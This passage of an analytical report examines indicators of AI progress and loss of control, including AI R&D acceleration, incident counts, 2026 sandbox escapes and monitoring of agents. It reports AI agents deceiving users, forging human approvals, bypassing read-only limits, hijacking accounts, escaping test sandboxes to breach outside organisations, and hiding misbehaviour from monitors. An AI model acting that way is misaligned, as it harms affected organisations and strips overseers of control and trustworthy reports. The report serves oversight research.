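Revenue on this path could become enormous before the effect was obvious in GDP growth. A hypothetical industry that earned $100 billion and grew 4.7-fold a year would earn over $10 trillion after three years. Its extra revenue would equal less than 0.4% of world output in the first year and about 8% in the third, though some of that would replace other spending instead of adding to output. Watching revenue would therefore give an analyst a year or two more warning than watching GDP.

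These figures are reasonable evidence for Christiano's claim that weaker systems will earn a great deal before overwhelmingly powerful ones arrive. They are much weaker evidence about control, and they leave out the models that companies keep for their own research, where the largest changes of 2026 may have occurred.

### Research at Anthropic

On 5 November, the day of the first productivity estimate, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an unusually detailed study inside an AI company of whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal benchmark scores,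 training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

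The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration would be an error in the baseline. Anthropic's models are also getting close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

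AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, and linked this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but thought other factors had probably influenced how it began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI's contribution alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

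Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR's judgement is more credible because it published these facts, but people still have to take much on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) considers the central finding significant anyway, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

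If METR is roughly right, Anthropic made about two years' progress in one year, while American productivity grew by 2.4%, 0.1 percentage points above its average since 2019. Kokotajlo's view predicts a gap like this. Christiano's view also allows for one for a while, but for him to be right, the wider economy must catch up before AI can take over.

The acceleration was also hard to see from outside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became clear only once METR added unreleased Anthropic models. Even close observers had expected much less, according to Mowshowitz, who notes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

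Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI "dramatically accelerating" AI research, which is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version stated this with less certainty, and one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

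A threshold of 2 is not much use as an alarm when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought Anthropic already had, and the public data were compatible with both views. The measure still gives results much sooner than GDP does, because METR published a week after finishing its work and did not have to wait for AI to spread through the economy.

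Faster AI research is probably somewhat more likely in futures where people lose control of AI, because it leaves less time to make systems safe. But it would also happen in many futures where people keep control, and nobody knows how the two likelihoods compare. Faster research is more informative about lead time, because in the model with two delays it brings forward the date when AI can take over without necessarily bringing forward the date when growth rises.

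### More code and more agents

Other measures from inside AI companies suggest far larger speed-ups than METR's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Lines of code measure quantity, and AI may write more of them to do the same job.

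Even if coding really became eight times as fast, research would speed up by less. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time writing code. A ten-hour project would take her six and a half hours, so she would work about 1.5 times as fast. If coding became instant, she would still need six hours for everything else, so she could never exceed about 1.7 times her original speed. She might also have to wait for computing power to run her experiments, or spend longer checking code she had not written.

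OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has similar difficulties. At the start of 2026 the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, and the company warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these figures. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

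*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of four agents that together run for about 25 hours while a researcher works an eight-hour day. They might produce five useful experiments, or a few useful ones and some dead ends. Time spent retrying a failed step counts in full, so an inefficient agent could raise the ratio of agent workdays to human workdays by taking longer to do the same work.

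In November OpenAI followed this with a second publication on how its researchers spend their time and what they produce, as well as how much they use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model. Success rates are harder to inflate than running time. But if agents do well on some parts of research and badly on others, their average success rate depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose to give them.

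Asking staff how much faster they work with AI avoids the need to measure their output, but their answers may be unreliable. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of over three. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong, suspected that these numbers were inflated. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had shortened their tasks by about 20%, when it had lengthened them by 19%. People may still misjudge their own speed, even though AI has improved a great deal since then.

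METR also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that AI was not close to automating the company's research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. Self-reports are therefore a problem both because enthusiastic staff exaggerate and because a company can use them to argue that a threshold is still far away.

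Cotra tries to estimate the speed-up from results instead. Better AI comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each contributes 50 units of progress a year. If total progress doubles to 200 while compute still contributes 50, algorithms must contribute 150, three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the original progress, the same doubling would require them to contribute two and a half times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

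Progress in algorithms depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and compute stays fixed, the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

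The agreement is perhaps less impressive than it looks. If labour had a weight of 0.7 in the model instead of 0.5, the same acceleration would require only about 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The calculation also starts from METR's estimate, so it cannot confirm that estimate. Davidson (2026) argues more cautiously in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling without a matching increase in compute rules out the strongest claims that compute shortages prevent acceleration, but that such shortages might still start to matter later.

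### What interest rates can reveal

Market prices could be a better warning than any of these figures, because investors try to anticipate events and prices are not revised later. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made the best-known argument of this kind in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save now. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings, so the long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate should rise.

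In a standard economic model, the relationship is approximately

*r = ρ + γg + δ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, *γ* is how strongly people want to even out consumption over time, and *δ* is the annual risk of extinction. Suppose *ρ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, *r* is 3%.

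Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, whether it led to rapid growth or to extinction. They argued that anyone who disagreed should bet on higher rates. In data from many countries, they found that faster expected growth went with higher real rates. The link between extinction risk and real rates is harder to test.

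*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. It found that long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or extreme abundance less likely. However, bond prices respond only to what surprises investors, so yields could fall even after an impressive release if investors had expected a better model. The study also covered few releases, and much else affects bond yields over several weeks.

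Interest rates were rising again by the end of 2026. According to Mutikani, the Federal Reserve looked set in December to raise its overnight rate to between 4.00% and 4.25%, and investors were leaning towards another rise in January. This does not test the argument, which concerns long-term real rates, because the Federal Reserve sets a short-term rate that is not adjusted for inflation. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise long-term real rates, even if no investor expected explosive growth or extinction.

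Low interest rates would not be very reassuring either. An extinction risk of 0.5% a year would amount to about 14% over 30 years, but it would add only half a percentage point to interest rates, which is well within the range of ordinary movements. Investors also have little reason to correct a price that ignores the risk, because someone who bets on higher rates can profit only if other investors recognize the risk before extinction happens.

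If rates did rise sharply, the cause would still be unclear. In the example above, the rate would rise from 3% to 11% if investors expected growth of 10% a year, or if they expected growth of 2% and an 8% annual risk of extinction. The rise would be strong evidence that investors expected something extraordinary, but it would be equally likely under either expectation (a likelihood ratio of 1). Comparing other prices might help, since a boom should be better for company profits than extinction. But people could also lose control gradually while their incomes grew by 10% a year, and interest rates and profits might then look the same as in a boom that people still controlled.

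## What incident reports have shown

Productivity, revenue and share prices mostly measure how useful AI is. Incident reports record AI systems doing things nobody wanted, so they should be better evidence of whether people are keeping control. Narayanan and Kapoor's view and Christiano's failure story both include many small failures that people fix, so a large number of minor incidents doesn't favour either. It would be more useful to know whether AI systems misbehave more often than they used to, and whether minor incidents come before serious ones.

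### A count of scheming on X

The most systematic count comes from *Scheming in the wild*. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience searched X for posts that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm and that included an image or a link to a conversation. They found 3,391,950 posted between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded posts clearly unrelated to scheming, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each one, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence of scheming from 0 to 9.

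The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored 5 or more. A 5 means that a screenshot or transcript clearly shows something like misaligned or covert behaviour and an innocent explanation is less plausible, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is slightly doubtful. Many posts described the same event, so the researchers grouped posts with similar wording, merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, and checked 14 viral cases by hand. They also excluded anything that had happened in an experiment, which left 698 separate incidents.

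Two people scored 52 posts by hand to check the scores given by Opus 4.6. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. That is good for a judgement of this kind. But 52 posts are too few to detect a small error rate, and even a small error rate matters because almost all the posts are irrelevant. If the model wrongly accepted one irrelevant post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms. The number of incidents also depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182.

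No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice, although its owner's instructions had not asked for anything like that.

Most of the harm in the collection was small or easy to repair, and the worst was hard to classify as scheming. Google's Antigravity coding tool misread an instruction to clear a cache and wiped a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. Amazon's Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of the company's own cloud service, causing a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor comprehension might explain cases like these. The clearest deceptions usually did less damage. For example, over several months Grok gave a user ticket numbers and review dates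 for suggested edits to its encyclopedia, though no review process existed.

All 698 incidents are also cases that somebody noticed. Users who don't notice a deception can't post about it, so the collection contains only misbehaviour that the AI failed to hide or did not try to hide. It can show that AI systems sometimes deceive people in ordinary use, which earlier experiments could not, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

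### Use, rate and reporting

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month of their study and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming cannot explain the whole increase. False alarms probably cannot explain it either, since they should grow roughly in line with the number of posts. Most of the increase came in the last month, when several companies had just released more capable coding agents. Incidents averaged about 2 a day in the first month, 3.6 a day over the next three months and 10 a day in the last.

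The number of incidents that anyone counts depends on how much people use AI as well as on how it behaves:

*counted incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × chance of a report*

If people use agents three times as much and become 1.7 times as likely to report problems, the number of incident reports rises 5.1-fold, even though the agents behave as before. The table illustrates this with invented figures and shows two ways the number of reports could fall again.

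| Month | Sessions with agents | Incidents per 1,000 sessions | Share reported | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 10 | 5% | 50 |
| More use and more reporting | 300,000 | 10 | 8.5% | 255 |
| Then better models | 300,000 | 2 | 8.5% | 51 |
| Or better concealment | 300,000 | 10 | 1.7% | 51 |

The 5.1-fold rise in the example is slightly larger than the real one. If the growth in posts is a fair guide to the growth in reporting, changes in use and behaviour together account for the remaining 2.9-fold rise. The leading AI companies' revenue was growing fast enough in early 2026 to double in four months, and the use of agents may well have grown faster. Greater use could therefore explain most of that remaining rise. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that their figures cannot separate more use from a greater tendency to scheme.

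A falling count of reported incidents could therefore mean that models behave better or that they hide misbehavior better. This is Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem, applied to misbehavior that the public has to detect. A company that trained its models to avoid the incidents users complained about could get either result, or a mix of both.

Researchers could estimate the chance that an incident gets reported by comparing two sources. Suppose searches found 300 incidents on X and 100 on Reddit in a month, with 20 appearing on both. X then had a fifth of the incidents on Reddit. If it also had a fifth of all incidents, the true total would be about 1,500. That would probably be an underestimate, because dramatic incidents tend to spread to both sites. The method would also miss every deception that no user noticed.

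### The count since March

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs the count continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) repeats findings that the Observatory gave the Guardian, including that the monthly count almost doubled from June to July. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese account of the Observatory's August publication, gives the totals as 158 in June and 306 in July.

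The rise since June looks less alarming in a longer comparison. The Observatory recorded 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from about 5.3 a day in June but only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. AI use almost certainly grew by more than 8% between March and August, so the number of reports per use had probably fallen. Nobody seems to know why the count halved between March and June. Models may have improved, or users may have become less surprised by incidents such as agents deleting their files, and so reported fewer of them. The July rise is also hard to explain, because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had hacked another company, and people who read about that would have been more likely to post about their own agents.

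Total counts also don't show changes in the kind of incident. According to The News International, the researchers said that a growing proportion of cases showed more severe signs of deception. That trend would be more informative than the total, since heavier use alone should increase mild and severe cases by the same proportion. But the share of severe cases could also have grown because users became pickier about what they posted.

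In some of the July cases, agents inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent, or forged approvals that the rules required a human to give. A firm that measured human oversight by counting approvals would count the forged ones too.

### What the incident databases record

Most other collections of AI incidents come from news reports, and their editors strongly influence what gets in. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database's editors ran concentrated searches of Balkan and south-eastern European news for cases they had missed, so the count for the region would have risen whether or not AI had caused more trouble there. The editors warn that the database always holds only a fraction of what happens, and that readers should not treat its themed groupings as measures of frequency.

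MIT has sorted the database's incidents by type, and around half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, including a great deal of fraud and fake pornography. People cause these serious harms deliberately, so the harms could multiply even if humans kept full control of AI. A handful of agents escaping from their developers would barely change the total. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the database had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they identified on X, perhaps because an agent exceeding its permissions is rarely newsworthy.

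The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically collects news reports and counts news events. One entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, covers the Observatory's 300 or so July incidents, but the monitor classes it as a single incident. The OECD also points out that incidents have attracted more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. It is sensible to divide incidents by something, but AI news is the wrong choice because the share would fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' profits.

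Bollinger and colleagues rate incident databases as easy to use but only of medium value for detecting a loss of control. They rate public transcripts more highly, but still think public sources alone are not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with much confidence. Many of the most revealing records, such as companies' logs of what their models did, are private.

### The breakouts of 2026

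The most serious known cases of 2026 began inside AI companies' own tests. On 20 July OpenAI said that a pre-release model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused the model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the intrusion into Hugging Face a day later. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental one. By the end of the month, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it first reported, including customers of other companies that host AI systems.

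Anthropic began looking for similar cases after reading OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest intrusions dated from April, so about three months passed before Anthropic found them. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions.

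Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find these cases and identified six affected runs, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. Occasional spot checks are therefore very unlikely to catch failures this rare. Anthropic found them by looking specifically for signs that a model had reached the internet.

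The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) adds a case in which a Claude agent tried to manipulate people during cybersecurity testing that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted. Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. The disclosures are also a poor guide to how often breakouts happen, because both companies chose to investigate and publish. A developer with no known incidents might have safer models or might not have looked for incidents.

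People disagreed about whether to call the agents "rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used the word for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) also called them "rogue models". Anthropic blamed its own models' breaches on a misunderstanding with its testing partner, which had left internet access open, and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape, according to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026).

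The word "rogue" seems to fit the OpenAI case better than Anthropic's, though not perfectly. The European Union's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, says that OpenAI's models broke out to steal the solutions to their test, so they were pursuing something close to their assigned task by means that nobody had authorised. That counts as misalignment, but it is not evidence of a long-term plan. If Anthropic's account is right, its models may simply have carried out a hacking exercise on targets that nobody meant to include. The choice of word can affect the response, because a company that blames a configuration error will fix the configuration and may not ask why the model carried on once it had reached a real organisation's systems.

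### Whether earlier incidents gave warning

Several of the incidents reported on X look like small versions of what happened in July. OpenAI's Codex, running in what should have been a read-only mode, recognised the restriction in its written reasoning and wrote a file anyway. A Gemini agent that was only supposed to make plans started a second agent with permission to carry them out. After an operator revoked one agent's access to the chat service Discord, the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. Someone who read these reports in March could reasonably have predicted that a more capable agent would break out of a more secure environment.

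But they could not have predicted when or where it would happen. The highest-scoring incident on X was the blog post about matplotlib, which has little in common with hacking Hugging Face. The method also leaves out incidents in experiments, so a breakout from a company's test might not have been counted. The count also fell between March and June, just before OpenAI's disclosure, so an observer who used it to measure danger would have become less worried during those months.

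OpenAI's own records contained much more specific signs. The company's technical report on the incident describes how, in May, agents used an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised the same store and caused an outage. Agents then used a separate weakness to escape through the store to Hugging Face. If staff had treated the May activity as a serious warning, they would have had about two months to secure the store.

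The May activity is easier to recognize as a warning in hindsight. Its value as a warning depends on how many similar oddities came to nothing. To use invented numbers, if staff saw 50 such oddities in a year and one preceded a breakout, each would deserve a closer look but few would justify stopping the tests. Still, oddities that recur in the same place deserve more attention than a rise in the total number, because engineers can use them to find what to fix. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their tests after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

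### Texas City and near misses

Safety engineers in other industries have found that a good record on minor accidents can be misleading. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Managers had taken the refinery's low injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe, but the rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower is about to overflow with flammable liquid. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, the vent system of the unit that exploded had had eight serious releases of flammable material in the previous decade, and these were a far better warning than the injury rate.

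The incidents on X include both kinds of event. An agent that wipes a drive because it misread an instruction resembles a worker who trips on the stairs. The harm is real, but it comes from carelessness and should become rarer as agents get better at understanding instructions. An agent that notices a restriction and finds a way round it resembles a release of vapour, because the same behaviour could be catastrophic in an agent with more ability or access. A count that combines the two could fall while the second kind became more common, so it would be better to sort incidents by what went wrong than by the damage they did.

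Aviation regulators count near misses, which are events that could have caused an accident but didn't. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026) lists risks of collision, declared emergencies and engine failures alongside crashes. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite aviation's near-miss reporting as a model for what they want to do with AI.

The American scheme grew out of a warning that failed to reach the pilots who needed it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report such mistakes in confidence to NASA, which cannot punish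 them and passes the lessons on to everyone. Flying became much safer over the following decades, but better equipment and training also helped, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

NASA does not use the number of reports to measure how often a hazard occurs, for the same reasons that the counts on X are misleading. The scheme is useful because a single report can reveal a hazard that others share. For example, OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own within nine days, and Anthropic might not have looked for them otherwise.

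An important difference from aviation is that an AI system, unlike an aircraft, could learn to hide its near misses. Pilots sometimes hide theirs, which is why the American scheme protects them from punishment, but nobody has an equivalent for an AI system that developers will retrain if it reports its own misbehaviour. Near-miss reporting is therefore most useful for systems that are not hiding their failures or are still hiding them clumsily.

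### Do past incidents predict later ones?

Near misses are a useful warning only if they make later incidents more likely or reveal conditions that do. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small scale by examining whether an AI agent that has just made an error is more likely to make another, so that a supervisor should take over. For instance, an agent might misread a failing test, edit the wrong file and then use the misleading result to decide what to do next.

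Their model lets each error raise the expected rate of further errors for a while:

*rate now = base rate + Σ (effect of each past error, fading with time)*

In a made-up example, an agent might normally make one error an hour, and each error might raise that rate by two an hour at first, with the increase halving every ten minutes. Just after an error, the agent would make errors at three times its normal rate. An hour later, the increase would have almost disappeared.

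Yan and colleagues compared this model with an otherwise identical one that ignored past errors, fitting both to some of the data and testing them on the rest. The first dataset recorded coding agents at work on GitHub, and the test used 78 sessions containing 52 errors. The model that took past errors into account predicted the timing of errors better, by about 10 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3 to 18). On average, it gave what happened about 1.2 times the probability per error. The second dataset came from a benchmark in which agents perform tasks with conflicting goals and rules. It had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, and the gain was slightly smaller, at about 1.15 times per failure.

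Past errors therefore give a little information about later ones. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and their error labels for the GitHub data provisional. They had also tried other versions of the model before they settled on the larger test. The errors may cluster because some tasks are harder than others, even though both models allowed for some differences between tasks. In that case, a supervisor would still be right to pay more attention after an error, but correcting the error might not prevent the next one.

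The result applies to ordinary mistakes over minutes within one session. It doesn't show that a bad month on X makes a breakout more likely the next month. To test that, researchers would have to compare many months when agents behaved oddly with many when they didn't, at several companies, and see which were followed by breakouts. The companies hold most of the records researchers would need.

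## What delegation inside firms has shown

People who worry about delegation would rather watch how much work and authority firms give to AI than wait for incidents. AI companies are the most important to watch, because they use the most capable agents first and those agents help build later models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have disclosed about handoff, which it defines as the progressive delegation of AI research and development (R&D) to AI agents. Handoff is complete once agents build their own successors and no human directs, reviews or authorises the work.

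Pistillo and colleagues, of Apollo Research, write that the companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028. This claim seems too strong for OpenAI, at least, because the automated AI researcher it aims to have by March 2028 would work under human supervision.

### Execution, review and decisions

Apollo divides handoff into the delegation of execution, review and decision-making. Execution is the work itself, such as writing research code or filtering training data. Review means monitoring agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their work. Decision-making includes *direction-setting* (choosing research questions and experiments) and *authorisation* (approving steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a model release).

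In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people delegated some research decisions to AI agents and kept others. The project studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents carried out the work and set some of its direction by proposing the hypotheses and designing every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

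Pistillo and colleagues find that companies have delegated execution to AI the most and decision-making the least. But companies needn't delegate in that order. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, a kind of review, though they failed at most complex coding tasks in inference.

Waiting for people slows work down, so companies have a reason to keep delegating. According to Anthropic, its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. In a ten-hour session, that would be eight hours of waiting. Cutting four of those hours would finish the job in six hours, about 1.7 times as fast. Cutting the other four would finish it in two, which is three times as fast again. Each equal cut in waiting therefore brings a larger speed-up than the one before. But the 80% figure suggests that people are still heavily involved, since agents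 that didn't need human input wouldn't wait for it. Some of the waiting may just be sessions that staff left open overnight.

### What it means for AI to lead

Epoch AI has proposed a scale of six *automation levels* for research tasks, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task while people direct them closely, make the decisions and put the pieces together. At level 4, "AI leads", agents do most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, redirect the work when needed and approve the results.

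Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, applies this scale to the company's own R&D. AI led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, so people still closely directed roughly two thirds of the work. Anthropic found no measured category in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the concern that if AI moves from collaborating to leading, it would make more of the consequential decisions, such as what research to pursue.

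The rise in six months is striking, but the 26% doesn't support the claim in Apollo's summary that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. Under the report's definition, people still approve the results of work that AI leads. Later in the report, Pistillo and colleagues themselves find that consequential go/no-go decisions remain under human control.

An average can also hide the most important cases. A company with four equally large lines of research would report 25% if AI led a quarter of the tasks in each line, with people closely involved in all four. It would report the same figure if AI led every task in one line and none in the others, even though that one line would already run with little human direction. Apollo therefore wants companies to report automation levels for each kind of task and to identify any line in which AI leads everything.

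AI can lead many tasks without being able to run a research project well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique, but it suggests that people still contribute something important to research that agents mostly carry out.

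### Code and agent workdays

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its products and tools. The figure was over 80% in May, and only a few per cent before Claude Code's release in February 2025. It doesn't show who decided what the code should do or whether anyone understood it. It also can't rise much further, so it will be a poor measure of any future delegation.

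At OpenAI, agents in the research organisation worked 5.7 days for every human workday in November, up from 3.1 in mid-August. This raised their share of total working time from about 76% to 85%. Their share of the contribution is much smaller in EleutherAI's model, which assumes that humans still contribute about five times as much as AI. Both figures could be roughly right, because several agents might run all day to test one researcher's good idea.

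Counting hours or words is almost meaningless when agents work in large groups. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need between 3,500 and 4,500 years to read them all. Nobody had to, because a computer could check the finished proof.

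### Fifty transcripts a week

Most AI research produces nothing that a computer can check so conclusively, so companies use AI monitors to look for harmful behaviour in transcripts, the records of what agents did. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems then filter and summarise these, and people read about 50. The share of flagged transcripts that people read is

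*50 / 100,000 = 0.05%*

The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there must be between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week. Humans therefore review between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of them, or at most about one in a million. Apollo calculates that OpenAI's monitors escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding sessions for review. OpenAI's rate looks at least ten times higher, but it counts escalations, while Anthropic's counts transcripts that people read. Anthropic's figures also cover only its most-used internal platform.

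These rates cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also give agents their tasks and approve the results, so the rates don't mean that people never look at the other 99.9999% of the work.

Even within safety review, a low rate of human reading doesn't prove that oversight is weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents do something dangerous in ten of 100 million transcripts. If monitors flag nine of the ten, and filters then pass 50 transcripts to people, including eight of those nine, people will see eight dangerous transcripts by reading only 50. Someone who read a million transcripts at random would probably see none. Banks similarly examine only a tiny share of card payments and can still catch much of the fraud. But customers notice and report many of the frauds that banks miss, and an AI company may have no equivalent way to learn what its monitors missed.

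In the example, people depend entirely on the monitors and filters. If a new model learned to make dangerous work look harmless, people might see none of the ten transcripts but would still read 50 a week. The human review rate would not change, so by itself it carries almost no information. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening. Monitors may also have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, and OpenAI's agents have sometimes launched deployments with monitoring switched off.

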